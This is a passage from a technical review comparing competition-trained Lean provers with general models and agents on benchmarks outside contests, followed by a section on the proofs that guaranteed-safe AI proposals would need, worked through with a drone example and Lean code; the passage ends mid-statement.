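In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test of how much Lean tools can add to a general model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting goals and reading error messages, and compared it with the same model without tools and with two large competition-trained provers. They used three sets of problems: contest problems from NuminaMath-LEAN, algebra problems from a standard textbook, and quantum theory problems from a new collection that defines terms Mathlib lacks, such as "observable".

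| Problems | Sonnet 4 with tools | Sonnet 4 alone | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | Kimina-Prover, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests (300) | 51% | 5% | 28% | not comparable |
| Abstract algebra (100) | 64% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Quantum theory, easy | 100% | 54% | 88% | 72% |
| Quantum theory, intermediate | 92% | 18% | 48% | 34% |

(Kimina-Prover's contest score isn't comparable because the researchers selected the problems partly by whether it had solved them in training. The paper's overall quantum scores don't fit a single mix of easy and intermediate problems, so the table gives the two levels separately.)

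Sonnet 4 scored below the provers everywhere when it had no tools, but above them everywhere when it did. The low scores of general models in single-pass tests therefore understated what those models could prove in Lean.

Breen and colleagues conclude that specialized provers fail to generalize beyond their training, but their scores only partly support this. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did better on quantum theory problems, which use unfamiliar definitions, than on contest problems, presumably because the quantum problems were easier. It trailed the tool-using agent by 40 points in algebra and 23 points on contest problems, which suggests some extra weakness in algebra.

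Budgets could also explain part of that deficit. Each system had one attempt, but the agent's could include 200 calls to the model and last 25 minutes. The agent cost about $4 per problem and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 about 30 cents, so the same money would have bought about 13 attempts by the prover. On the algebra benchmark FATE-M, extra attempts more than doubled the prover's score.

Agents have improved quickly on PutnamBench. Ax-Prover solved 14% of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Requena and colleagues reached 54.7% in early 2026 with a deliberately simple agent. Better general models probably account for much of the later rise to 99.6%, though the agents also differ in design and budget.

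### LAMP and combinatorics on words

Combinatorics on words studies sequences of symbols, called words. A border of a word is a shorter word that both begins and ends it, so "ab" is a border of "abcab". That word has period 3, meaning each letter equals the letter three places later, if there is one. In general, a word of length n with a border of length b has period n − b. Mathlib has no library for this subject, so in *LAMP*, Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) wrote one with 93 definitions and lemmas. They then tested several systems on 90 theorems about words.

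Their agent, LAMP, has a planner that chooses a strategy and names useful lemmas, a builder that writes the Lean proof, and a verifier that runs Lean. All the systems received the same information about the new library:

| System | Theorems proved, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 1 (1.1%) |
| Kimina-Prover, 7B | 3 (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 8 (8.9%) |
| Kimi K2.6, a general model, without agents | 53 (58.9%) |
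| LAMP, using Kimi K2.6 | 87 (96.7%) |

LAMP failed on only two theorems that may be provable, because the third was false, as its planner had recognized.

The comparison between the provers and Kimi K2.6 on its own is the most relevant to generalization, since none of them had an agent's tools or repeated attempts. Kimi K2.6 leads by a large margin, and missing definitions can't explain the gap. But it is also a newer and much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition training.

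Goedel-Prover-V2's score also looks too low. When Srinivasan and Patawar checked the model on ten miniF2F problems, the 32B version solved only two and the smaller 8B version solved six. In another study, the 8B version solved 59% of miniF2F with a single attempt. A model at least that good would solve two or fewer of ten typical problems less than 2% of the time. Something in the setup, such as the prompt or the way the model was run, may have held the 32B version back.

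Srinivasan and Patawar overgeneralize when they argue that specialized provers have no way to use the library information they receive. In RLMEval, the same 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved far more research theorems when it had a project's auxiliary lemmas.

They also removed parts of LAMP, each time keeping the library text in the prompt and the limit of nine attempts. The system proved 84.4% of the theorems without tools and 85.6% with a single agent doing both the planning and the building. The drop was steepest on the 17 hardest theorems, where the number proved fell from 15 to 8 without tools and to 10 with one agent. The remaining losses were all on theorems of medium difficulty.

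Without tools, LAMP proved 23 more theorems than Kimi K2.6 alone, and the tools added another 11. About two thirds of LAMP's gain therefore came from planning, error messages and repeated attempts. The choice of model mattered even more than the tools. LAMP scored 88.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Small provers as components of agents

In some agents, a general model plans the proof and a small prover writes the Lean. In *ProofCompass* (2025), a general model guides an older DeepSeek prover. Together they solved 55.3% of miniF2F with 128 attempts per problem. The prover alone solved 51.6% with 128 attempts and 54.9% with 3,200.

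The small prover does more in the system that Davis describes. Goedel-Prover-V2 attempts each theorem first and revises its failed proofs, which is enough to solve 90.4% of the contest problems in miniF2F. GPT-5 writes a sketch only when this fails, and the resulting lemmas go back to Goedel-Prover-V2. Hilbert, which divides the work similarly, solved 462 PutnamBench problems, compared with 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, so planning and a larger search make a big difference on harder problems.

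These comparisons measure what a general model adds to a small prover. Measuring what the small prover adds would require replacing it with a general model and keeping the rest of the agent the same. In the closest example, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Goedel-Code-Prover to write lemma proofs raised the VERINA score from 58.2% to 68.8%. That prover was trained on programs, so the result may not apply to one trained on competition problems. *LEAP* (2026), whose agent uses only general models, suggests that a hybrid could work well but doesn't test one.

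A competition-trained prover may also be unable to act as an agent without further training. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2 almost completely lost the ability to call tools, scoring close to zero on a general test of this skill where its base model scored 89.4%. Training the prover on as few as 100 examples, all using Lean tools, raised its score on one part of this general test from 4.6% to 83.8%. Its score on the textbook exercises in ProofNet also rose, from 21.5% to 25.8% with 32 attempts, partly because it could now look up theorems that it could not produce from memory.

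## Reasons proposed for the drop

Many of the researchers who measured these drops blame competition training. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition training rewards a narrow range of definitions, tactics and tasks.
2. The skills a prover learns this way work mainly within that range.
3. Provers therefore score lower everywhere else.

Competition training is narrow, and the skills it teaches carry over only partly to other mathematics. But scores would also fall if the new theorems were harder or if the provers lacked lemmas they needed, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to competition training.

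### How much carries over from contests

Contest proofs use little of Mathlib. *Lean Refactor* counts how many existing definitions and lemmas a proof depends on. The average is 2.7 for miniF2F and 10.7 for PutnamBench, but between 35 and 41 for four research projects. Longer proofs tend to cite more, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Competition training also seldom varies the task, which is nearly always to prove a complete, standalone theorem.

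Tests of Goedel-Prover-V2 before and after its Lean training give a rough idea of how much carries over. Lin and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B, a general model, fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million Lean examples and then used reinforcement learning. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, researchers gave the model 32 attempts per theorem at each stage. They also tested how well it could call general tools, such as weather services and databases:

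| Model | miniF2F, out of 244 | ProofNet, out of 186 | General tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35 | 25 | 89.4% |
| After fine-tuning on Lean | 205 | 40 | 4.6% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 214 | 42 | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuned model after 100 examples of Mathlib search | 200 | 48 | 83.8% |

Fine-tuning let the model prove 170 more contest problems but only 15 more of ProofNet's textbook exercises. The gain may be broader than this suggests, because ProofNet is harder and many of its Lean statements contain mistakes. The 15 extra proofs are a 60% increase, so the training did help outside contests. Qwen3-32B had a search tool for Mathlib, which the next two models did not use.

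Comparisons between models with the same base show that some skills transfer beyond contest mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 beat DeepSeek-R1 by 28 points on undergraduate algebra and 30 points on Turing machines. The evidence is still consistent with these skills helping much more with contests than with other theorems.

### Unfamiliar definitions

Taylor and colleagues argue that scores drop on TaoBench because the provers can work only with Mathlib's definitions. If they are right, restating a theorem with new definitions should lower a prover's score even when the mathematics stays the same. Scores did fall on TaoBench, but mostly in set theory, and the new definitions also kept the provers from using Mathlib's lemmas.

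New definitions can't explain the low scores on FATE-H, because its graduate algebra problems mostly use definitions already in Mathlib. In the renaming experiment on the Natural Number Game, scrambling the names made no significant difference to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's accuracy, which doesn't fit that explanation either.

Definitions might also cause trouble within competition mathematics. Combinatorics problems often introduce their own concepts, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes combinatorics as a common weakness of both language models and Lean provers. The evidence is weak, though, because its developers found serious errors in the statements of CombiBench, the benchmark they used for combinatorics.

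It remains untested whether provers can handle definitions that work differently from Mathlib's when they also receive a full set of lemmas about them.

### Poor knowledge of Mathlib

Provers often cite lemmas that don't exist. If this is a major cause of the drop, giving provers a tool to search the library should restore much of the lost score, especially on theorems whose proofs depend heavily on library lemmas.

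*REAL-Prover* tests this with a 7-billion-parameter model that builds proofs one step at a time. Before each step, the system searches Mathlib for theorems relevant to the current Lean goal and adds them to the prompt. The model proposes several tactics, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the system continues from the most promising goal. Nearly half of the training examples came from Mathlib, and only about 15% came from NuminaMath's competition problems.

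To isolate the effect of search, the researchers trained another copy of the prover on the same data without the search results. It proved 63 of the 141 theorems in an early version of FATE-M, while the copy with search proved 80. On ProofNet, whose exercises also depend on Mathlib, search raised the total only from 42 to 44.

An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, proved 59 of the same FATE-M theorems with the same budget. Most of REAL-Prover's 21-theorem lead therefore came from search, and comparatively little came from its broader training data. But REAL-Prover was trained without reinforcement learning, which probably hid some of the benefit of its data. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scored 63.5% to REAL-Prover's 54.1%, though with a larger budget.

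One theorem from the paper shows what a search can contribute. If f maps a p-group G onto a group H and preserves multiplication, then H is also a p-group. A p-group is a group in which the order of every element is a power of a prime p.

With search, the prover found that Mathlib already contains the theorem, as `IsPGroup.of_surjective`, and cited it in a one-line proof. Without search, it unfolded the definition of a p-group and argued about individual elements. Every element of H is f(m) for some m in G, and m^(pᵏ) is the identity for some k, so f(m)^(pᵏ) is the identity too. That proof also passed, but for a harder theorem, a proof from the definition could be too long.

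Goedel-Prover-V2 also benefited from search after learning to use the tool from 100 examples. With search, it proved 8 more ProofNet exercises but 5 fewer miniF2F problems, which is consistent with library knowledge mattering more outside contests. In 36 of its 48 successful ProofNet proofs, it used at least one lemma, such as Wilson's theorem, whose name it had never produced without search. However, it had already solved 40 exercises without search. If the 48 include those 40, it had proved at least 28 of the 36 without the new lemmas, so they were often convenient but not necessary.

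Search helps a prover less when the prover has not learned to use it. *Lean Finder* reports that scores mostly stayed the same, with modest gains on some benchmarks, when its search engine supplied lemmas to existing provers without retraining them.

Knowing the right lemmas is not always enough either. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes LeanHammer, a tool that passes Lean goals to automated solvers. Even with the lemmas from the existing proofs, it proved fewer than half of a set of Mathlib theorems. (LeanHammer is not a competition-trained prover, so a language model might use the same lemmas better.)

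General models also make many mistakes about what Mathlib contains. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Verification*, classified 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1's attempts at applied mathematics and found that about 47% involved theorems or definitions that don't exist. Such mistakes can therefore lower a prover's score even if competition training didn't cause them.

### Abilities lost in specialization

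Although reinforcement learning used only Lean problems, it restored a little of Goedel-Prover-V2's lost ability to call tools. The researchers also blended the fine-tuned prover's weights with those of Qwen3-32B in different proportions. As Qwen's share increased, the ability to call tools recovered but the Lean scores fell, so no blend kept both abilities.

The 100 training examples, which the two models produced together, worked much better. Qwen3-32B called the search tool but wrote poor Lean, and only about 0.4% of its proofs passed. The researchers kept its searches and had Goedel-Prover-V2 write the proofs, which raised the success rate to 21%. They then trained on 100 of the successful examples, 128 times each.

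*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* concludes that specialization had suppressed the ability to use tools, not erased it. The ability recovered quickly, and training on one Lean tool restored the use of unrelated tools in another format, which supports this conclusion. But the recovery was incomplete. When no available tool was relevant, Qwen3-32B correctly refrained from calling one 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the retrained prover.

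The provers had no tools on most of the benchmarks discussed, so this loss can't have lowered their scores there. The loss matters when someone uses a prover as an agent.

A loss of instruction following could lower scores more in ordinary tests. Yang and colleagues blame it for the provers' poor results on AMBER, a benchmark of 200 applied mathematics problems. Many of these require the model to construct an answer before proving it correct. For example, to minimize ½xᵀAx − bᵀx, where A is a symmetric positive-definite matrix, the model must define the solution, x = A⁻¹b, and then prove that it gives the minimum.

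According to Yang and colleagues, specialized provers often skip the definition or try to fill it in with proof tactics, a habit they call "tactical overfitting". But the scores are only weak evidence that these provers do worse than general-purpose models. With 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each solved 12 problems, GPT-5.1 solved 9, and the specialized Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover each solved 8. No model solved any of the hard problems. Even if Gemini solved the same 8 problems as one of the provers and 4 more, a 4–0 split in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

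The evidence about context and reflection is also mixed. In RLMEval, a project's auxiliary lemmas helped Kimina-Prover only a little but helped both DeepSeek provers a lot. In FATE, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reflected less effectively than DeepSeek-R1, but its informal proofs were about as reliable as DeepSeek-V3's. That prover may never have had the skill it supposedly lost. To show a loss, researchers would have to compare a prover with its own base model on the same tasks, as in the tool-use study.

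### Finding auxiliary lemmas

Contest problems rarely need a long series of lemmas, so competition training may not teach a prover to invent them. If so, the provers should improve when another model plans the proof or a person supplies the intermediate results, and they do. Access to a project's lemmas raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score in RLMEval. In the Goedel-Code-Prover experiments, a search that splits goals into lemmas greatly improved general models' scores on proofs about programs.

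However, planning also helps on PutnamBench, so the weakness at finding lemmas appears in competition mathematics too. That weakness also doesn't explain the many FATE-H failures in which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had a correct informal proof but couldn't write a valid Lean version.

### Writing whole proofs without feedback

A whole-proof model gets no feedback on an early step until it has finished the proof, while a step-by-step prover can try something else as soon as a step fails. The whole-proof model's score should therefore fall further on unfamiliar theorems.

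Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, compared the two approaches on OptBench, which contains 400 theorems from a Lean library about mathematical optimization. All the provers had 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Prover | Method | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | Whole proof | | 23 | 43 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proof | | 50 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proof | | 57 | 75 |
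| BFS-Prover-V2 | Step by step | 53 | 128 | |

Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step prover can unfold an unfamiliar definition, inspect the resulting goal and look for a lemma that fits. This is plausible, but one attempt by BFS-Prover-V2 is a search through many partial proofs, so the table doesn't compare the models at equal amounts of computing. The larger BFS-Prover-V2 did only slightly better than the best whole-proof models on the program-correctness tasks.

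Training a model to use feedback has also had mixed results. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that builds Lean's responses into a prover's reasoning. This training raised a small Kimina prover's score on ProofNet by 6.4 points, but slightly lowered DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on ProverBench, which mixes contest problems and textbook exercises.

The SorryDB and Ax-Prover results show that general models gain a lot from error messages. For this explanation to hold, competition-trained provers would have to gain more from error messages on unfamiliar theorems than on contest problems, and it is still unclear whether they would.

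### Plain difficulty

Harder problems can cause a large drop even when the definitions and subject stay the same. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which describes a recent family of Lean provers, reports that the 32-billion-parameter version solves 93.0% of miniF2F but only 13.8% of PutnamBench (93 of 672 problems). General models also did badly on FATE-H and on the verification conditions from C code when they had to write whole proofs without tools.

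Difficulty does not seem to be the only cause, because a system that does better on contests often does not do better elsewhere. REAL-Prover trails DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on miniF2F but beats it in algebra. Goedel-Prover-V2 leads GPT-5.1 on TaoBench's Mathlib versions but trails it on Tao's originals. Difficulty alone would not obviously reverse the order, although differences in search tools or the number of attempts complicate both comparisons.

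How difficult a benchmark looks also depends on the budget. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) presents an open model for Lean with 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active at a time. It had eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem, with different limits on the length of an attempt:

| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved, out of 672 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
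| 4 million | 587 |

At the lowest token limit in the table, this model would appear almost unable to solve PutnamBench problems. Many tests of competition-trained provers allowed far fewer tokens, so the provers may have failed some problems because the proofs were too long for the token limit.

### Changing what a prover trains on

If narrow training causes the drop, broader training should reduce it. OptProver shows that it can, though the source of the proofs added to the training data may matter as much as their subject.

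Li and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter BFS-Prover-V2, which had been trained mainly on competition problems. They used language models to translate textbooks on real and convex analysis into Lean, which produced about 2,000 theorems and 40,000 proof steps. When they fine-tuned the prover directly on these steps, its score on OptBench fell.

The researchers attribute this to a difference in style. The textbook proofs taught the prover tactics that Lean accepts but that don't lead to a finished proof in its own search. They give the example of proving that

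Σ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0

for positive numbers uᵢ and vᵢ. A prover might split off Σ vᵢ, which is obviously positive, and then try to show that the rest is nonnegative too. But if every uᵢ and vᵢ is 1, each remaining term is −1, so that plan can't succeed. The language models may also have written poor proofs, which would be a simpler explanation for the decline.

The team then used expert iteration. The prover worked on theorems from Mathlib, and the training also drew on the textbooks and about 7,000 translated problems in analysis and linear algebra. With 32 attempts per theorem, the new training had these effects:

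| Model | OptBench, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2, 7B | 128 |
| After two rounds of expert iteration | 200 |
| After further training to avoid unproductive steps | 221 |

After the extra training, OptProver also solved 49 ProofNet exercises, up from 42, but only about as many miniF2F problems as before, so the training did not improve it on everything. The results also show that a model of this size can solve many of the OptBench problems it originally failed. But the researchers did not give another copy the same amount of extra training on contest problems, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the new subjects.

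Mistral AI also changed the form of the task. The company says it trained the first Leanstral to work in realistic Lean repositories. Leanstral 1.5 was trained with two kinds of reinforcement learning. In one, the model proves or disproves a theorem and revises its answer using Lean's error messages. In the other, it works as a developer would, editing files, running commands, inspecting goals, filling gaps in a project and building auxiliary lemmas.

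Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 scored 100% on miniF2F, 87% on FATE-H and 34% on FATE-X. On FLTEval, a test based on real changes to the Fermat's Last Theorem project, it scored 43.2% with eight attempts, up from 31.9% for its predecessor. It solved 87% of PutnamBench with the same number of attempts, but the gap may simply be because FLTEval is harder.

Mistral AI also says that Leanstral handles programs well despite training mainly on mathematics. For example, it used over 2.7 million tokens to prove that insertion and deletion in an AVL tree, a self-balancing data structure, take time proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size. In another test, Leanstral wrote correctness properties for code from 57 repositories and flagged 47 violations. Only 11 were genuine bugs, 5 of them new, so the properties often seem to have misstated what the programs were supposed to do.

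These figures come from the company, which published no comparison with a version that lacked the repository training. Leanstral shows that a specialized prover can work well outside contests, but its success could come from the training tasks, the training data, the tools or the very large token budget. The cause of Goedel-Code-Prover's results is similarly unclear, because it combined training on programs with a new search method.

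### An experiment that could separate the causes

A controlled experiment would vary the training statements and keep everything else the same:

1. Researchers take one base model and train three copies with equal computing budgets. One copy sees contest problems with Mathlib's definitions. Another sees the same problems restated with many different definitions. The last sees a mixture of contest problems, advanced mathematics, project theorems and programs.
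2. They test every copy on paired statements, one with familiar definitions and one with unfamiliar ones. Both versions come with the lemmas needed for proofs of similar length.
3. They use the same number of attempts, token limit and tools throughout, then compare how far each copy's score falls between the two versions.

Suppose the copy trained on ordinary contest problems falls from 70% to 40%, while the copy trained on varied definitions falls from 68% to 60%. The drop is 8 points instead of 30, so about 22 points come from a lack of variety in the definitions. If both copies fell by 30 points, varied definitions would have made no difference. The copy trained on the mixture would show whether a wider range of subjects and tasks helps instead.

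Two copies of a prover trained with equal computing budgets might not get equal amounts of useful training. A prover learns from the proofs that pass, and it would probably find fewer of them for advanced theorems. Researchers should therefore report the number of successful training proofs and, if possible, repeat the experiment with the same number for each copy. They would also need many test pairs. With 150 pairs, as in TaoBench, a difference of less than about 12 percentage points between the two copies' drops could easily be due to chance if about 30% of outcomes changed between the versions in a pair.

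None of the studies described so far ran this experiment. OptProver comes closest, because it starts from one prover and changes the training statements. However, it does not include a copy of that prover given an equal amount of extra training on contest problems, or a test on paired statements. The *REAL-Prover* comparison keeps the training problems the same and varies only the search.

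## What guaranteed-safe AI would need proved about world models

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems whose safety other people can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing is not enough for systems that could do serious damage, because testers can miss a failure and the system may later face untested situations. It calls for each such system to have a quantitative guarantee, ideally a formal proof. For a very simple world model, the necessary theorems are short enough to prove by hand. But the proofs would be useful only if the model described the world well enough.

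### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model describes what could happen after each action the AI system takes. The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier works out how well the system meets the specification, according to the world model. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that covers other road users, the weather and the car's own components, and a specification of ranked driving rules.

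In the formal definition, a policy π chooses actions based on past observations. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It can return several distributions because the designers may not know the exact probabilities, and the guarantee should then hold for all of them. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of an accident within an hour. The verifier calculates, bounds or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result is in a permitted range, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose by collective deliberation.

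*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't claim that its three-part structure is new. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) had already described verification as having three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check.

### Which parts need a formal proof

Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of assurance besides formal proof. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10:

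- Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised tests to automated searches for inputs that cause failures.
- Levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every possible input if they ran forever.
- Level 8 also gives a limit on how much remains uncovered after a finite time.
- Level 9 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct, relative to the world model. A proof that failure is impossible belongs here too.
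- Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.

The framework's definition allows an "asymptotic guarantee", which levels 6 and 7 provide, but Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, explains that an estimate which becomes correct only in the long run may be wrong today, because the method may not yet have found an important way for the system to fail.

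Most kinds of world model in the guaranteed-safe AI framework need no formal proof of their own. For example, human experts might audit a model that machine learning helped to write. The most ambitious proposal is to prove the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. No theorem can show that the safety specification matches what its writers intended.

Automated provers would be used mostly in the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training one on the whole literature of mathematics and computer science, with one model translating statements into formal language and another proving them. Competition-trained provers were developed in much the same way, through autoformalization and reinforcement learning, but on different problems. The proofs could be too long for anyone to read and still be trusted, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm them. People would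 still have to read the world model and the specification, just as a Lean user has to read the statement of a theorem.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also cites the rise in the best miniF2F score from 26% to 63% in a year as a sign that automated verification could soon help secure software. That inference depends on skill at contest problems carrying over to proofs about programs.

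### Six kinds of theorem

Dalrymple and colleagues do not list the individual theorems that a formal version of their framework would need. At least six kinds would come up:

1. **The model is well formed.** If P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, then P(s, a, s′) ≥ 0 for every s′, and Σ P(s, a, s′) = 1 when we add over all s′.
2. **A certificate's conditions hold.** One common kind of certificate is a function V that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The remaining condition is that E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) + c for every safe state x, where x′ is the next state, E is the expected value and c is a constant.
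3. **The conditions imply the safety bound.** Given the conditions on V, Pr(an unsafe state within N steps of x₀) ≤ V(x₀) + cN.
4. **A simpler model covers every behaviour of a finer one.** If x can move to x′ in the finer model and y represents x, then y can move to some y′ that represents x′. When the models include probabilities, those must match or be bounded as well.
5. **The controller meets the assumptions made about it.** For every allowed input x, the output π(x) is in the set G(x) that the safety proof assumes. This is a program-correctness theorem, with a precondition and a postcondition.
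6. **Guarantees for parts combine.** If Pr(F₁) ≤ p₁ and Pr(F₂) ≤ p₂, then Pr(F₁ or F₂) ≤ p₁ + p₂.

The last rule holds even if the two failures have a common cause. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a stronger rule for redundant parts. If two components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is at most 1/n². Independence is a claim about the world, so the verifier has to take it from the world model. The failures would not be independent if, for example, a power cut could disable both components.

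Some of these theorems need proving only once. A library could contain the proof that the certificate conditions imply the bound, and every later project could cite it. The conditions themselves need a new proof for each system.

### A drone in gusts of wind

Suppose a drone has to stay within 10 metres of a straight course. Let x be its distance from the course in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other. Every second, the controller removes a tenth of the deviation and the wind adds a disturbance w:

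x′ = 0.9x + w

The unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 10.

Assume first that the wind never moves the drone by more than half a metre in a second, so |w| ≤ 0.5. If |x| ≤ 5, then

|x′| ≤ 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5

so the drone can't leave the set |x| ≤ 5. A set that the system can't leave is called an invariant, and it works like the loop invariants in program verification. A drone that starts within 5 metres of its course stays there forever, and so never reaches 10 metres.

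A smaller interval such as |x| ≤ 4 would not work, because a gust could move the drone from 4 to 4.1. The safe set itself would work in this example, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 is less than 10, but it usually would not work in a realistic model. If the model also included the drone's sideways speed, a drone at 9 metres could already be moving outwards too fast to stop in time. The prover would then have to find an invariant that limits speed and position together, much as it had to invent a more general lemma for `FindSingleNumber`.

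The other obligations are also easy to state for this drone. A finer model might split the disturbance into a regular sway, 0.3 sin(k) at second k, and turbulence of at most 0.2. Together these never exceed 0.5, so the simpler model allows every movement that the finer one does. The controller should output −0.1x, but a real program rounds its numbers. If we prove that the program's output is within 0.01 of −0.1x, and the wind contributes at most 0.49, the rounding error and wind together stay within the limit of 0.5.

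### Random gusts

A fixed limit on the wind may be unrealistic. We can instead model the gusts as random and independent, with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so a typical gust moves the drone by about 10 centimetres. There may then be no largest possible gust, in which case no bounded set is invariant, but we can still bound the probability of leaving the safe region.

As a certificate, take V(x) = x²/100. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 exactly when the drone is in an unsafe state. Its expected value after one step is

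E[V(x′)] = E[(0.9x + w)²]/100 = (0.81x² + 1.8x·E[w] + E[w²])/100 = 0.81V(x) + 0.0001

because E[w] = 0 and E[w²] = 0.01. This is at most V(x) + 0.0001, so the condition holds with c = 0.0001.

To get from this condition to a probability, let pₙ(x) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps, starting from x. We can prove by induction that

pₙ(x) ≤ V(x) + cn

- For n = 0, the probability is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise. In an unsafe state V(x) is at least 1, and in a safe state it is at least 0, so the inequality holds.
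- Suppose it holds for n. If x is unsafe, then pₙ₊₁(x) = 1 ≤ V(x). If x is safe, the drone first moves to x′ and then has n steps left, so pₙ₊₁(x) = E[pₙ(x′)] ≤ E[V(x′)] + cn ≤ V(x) + c + cn = V(x) + c(n + 1).

For a drone that starts at x = 1, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 1,000 seconds is therefore at most 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.11. In the framework's terms, the controller is π, the equation with its random gusts is m, and the verifier shows that ψ(π, m), the probability of getting 10 metres off course within 1,000 seconds, is at most 0.11.

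Functions that can rise by a constant amount per step in expectation are called c-martingales. In *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) state the same bound for systems like this one and derive it from an older theorem. The proof by induction is closer to the one in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), which compares the certificate at each step with the exact probability of failure.

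Earlier certificates for random systems required that V never rise in expectation. *Reachability Verification for Stochastic Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) calls that condition often too restrictive, and V fails it here because gusts always raise V when the drone is exactly on course. When the condition does hold, it gives a bound for all time, whereas the bound V(x) + cn grows with every step and reaches 1 after 9,900 seconds. If the gusts follow a normal distribution, no useful bound for all time exists, because a large enough gust will eventually come.

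Jagtap and colleagues also handle more complicated specifications, such as a rule that a system starting in one region must always avoid at least one of two others. They split the ways of breaking the rule into simpler steps from one region to another, find a certificate for each step and combine the bounds.

### How loose the bound is

If the gusts follow a normal distribution, the true probability over 1,000 seconds is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, far below the figure of 11%. Once the effect of its starting point had faded, the drone's position would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 metres around the course, so 10 metres is more than 40 standard deviations away.

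However, the proof uses only the mean and variance of the gusts. Suppose that w is nearly always 0, but once in 12,100 seconds on average it is 11 or −11, with equal probability. The mean is still 0 and the variance 0.01. The first such gust pushes the drone past 10 metres in either direction, and the probability of at least one in 1,000 seconds is about 7.9%. So no certificate can give a bound below 7.9% without assuming more about the wind.

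Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, improve the bound by keeping the factor that the simpler argument discards. In the example, E[V(x′)] is 0.81V(x) + 0.0001, and the controller's pull towards the course is what makes the first term smaller than V(x). Their theorem then gives

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.104

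which is only slightly better than 0.11.

If we assume normally distributed gusts, a different certificate gives a much smaller bound. The function W(x) = exp(5x² − 500) is also at least 1 exactly when |x| ≥ 10, and it rises by less than 0.06 × e⁻⁵⁰⁰ per step in expectation. The same induction then gives a bound below 10⁻²⁰⁰. This proof needs a harder integral and a much stronger assumption about the gusts, namely the exact shape of their distribution. It would be invalid for a drone that meets occasional violent gusts.

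Santoyo and colleagues search for polynomial certificates with an optimization method instead of by hand. The method rewrites each condition so that some polynomial must be a sum of squares, which guarantees that the polynomial is never negative. For the drone, V(x) + c − E[V(x′)] is 0.0019x², which is a square. Higher-degree polynomials tend to give better bounds but take longer to compute. The search does not have to be trustworthy if a proof assistant checks the result, though rounded coefficients may first have to be replaced with exact fractions.

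### The statements in Lean

With a limit on the wind, the invariant condition is a short exercise about inequalities:

```lean
theorem stays_within_five (x w : ℝ)
    (hx : |x| ≤ 5) (hw : |w| ≤ 1 / 2) :
    |9 / 10 * x + w| ≤ 5 := by
  obtain ⟨h₁, h₂⟩ := abs_le.mp hx
  obtain ⟨h₃, h₄⟩ := abs_le.mp hw
  exact abs_le.mpr ⟨by linarith, by linarith⟩
```

The first two lines of the proof turn each absolute value into a lower and an upper bound, and `linarith` combines them. The statement covers one step, so a separate induction has to extend it to all later times.

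For random gusts, the condition on V involves an integral over the distribution P of the wind. Here is a sketch of the statement:

```lean
theorem drift (P : Measure ℝ) [IsProbabilityMeasure P]
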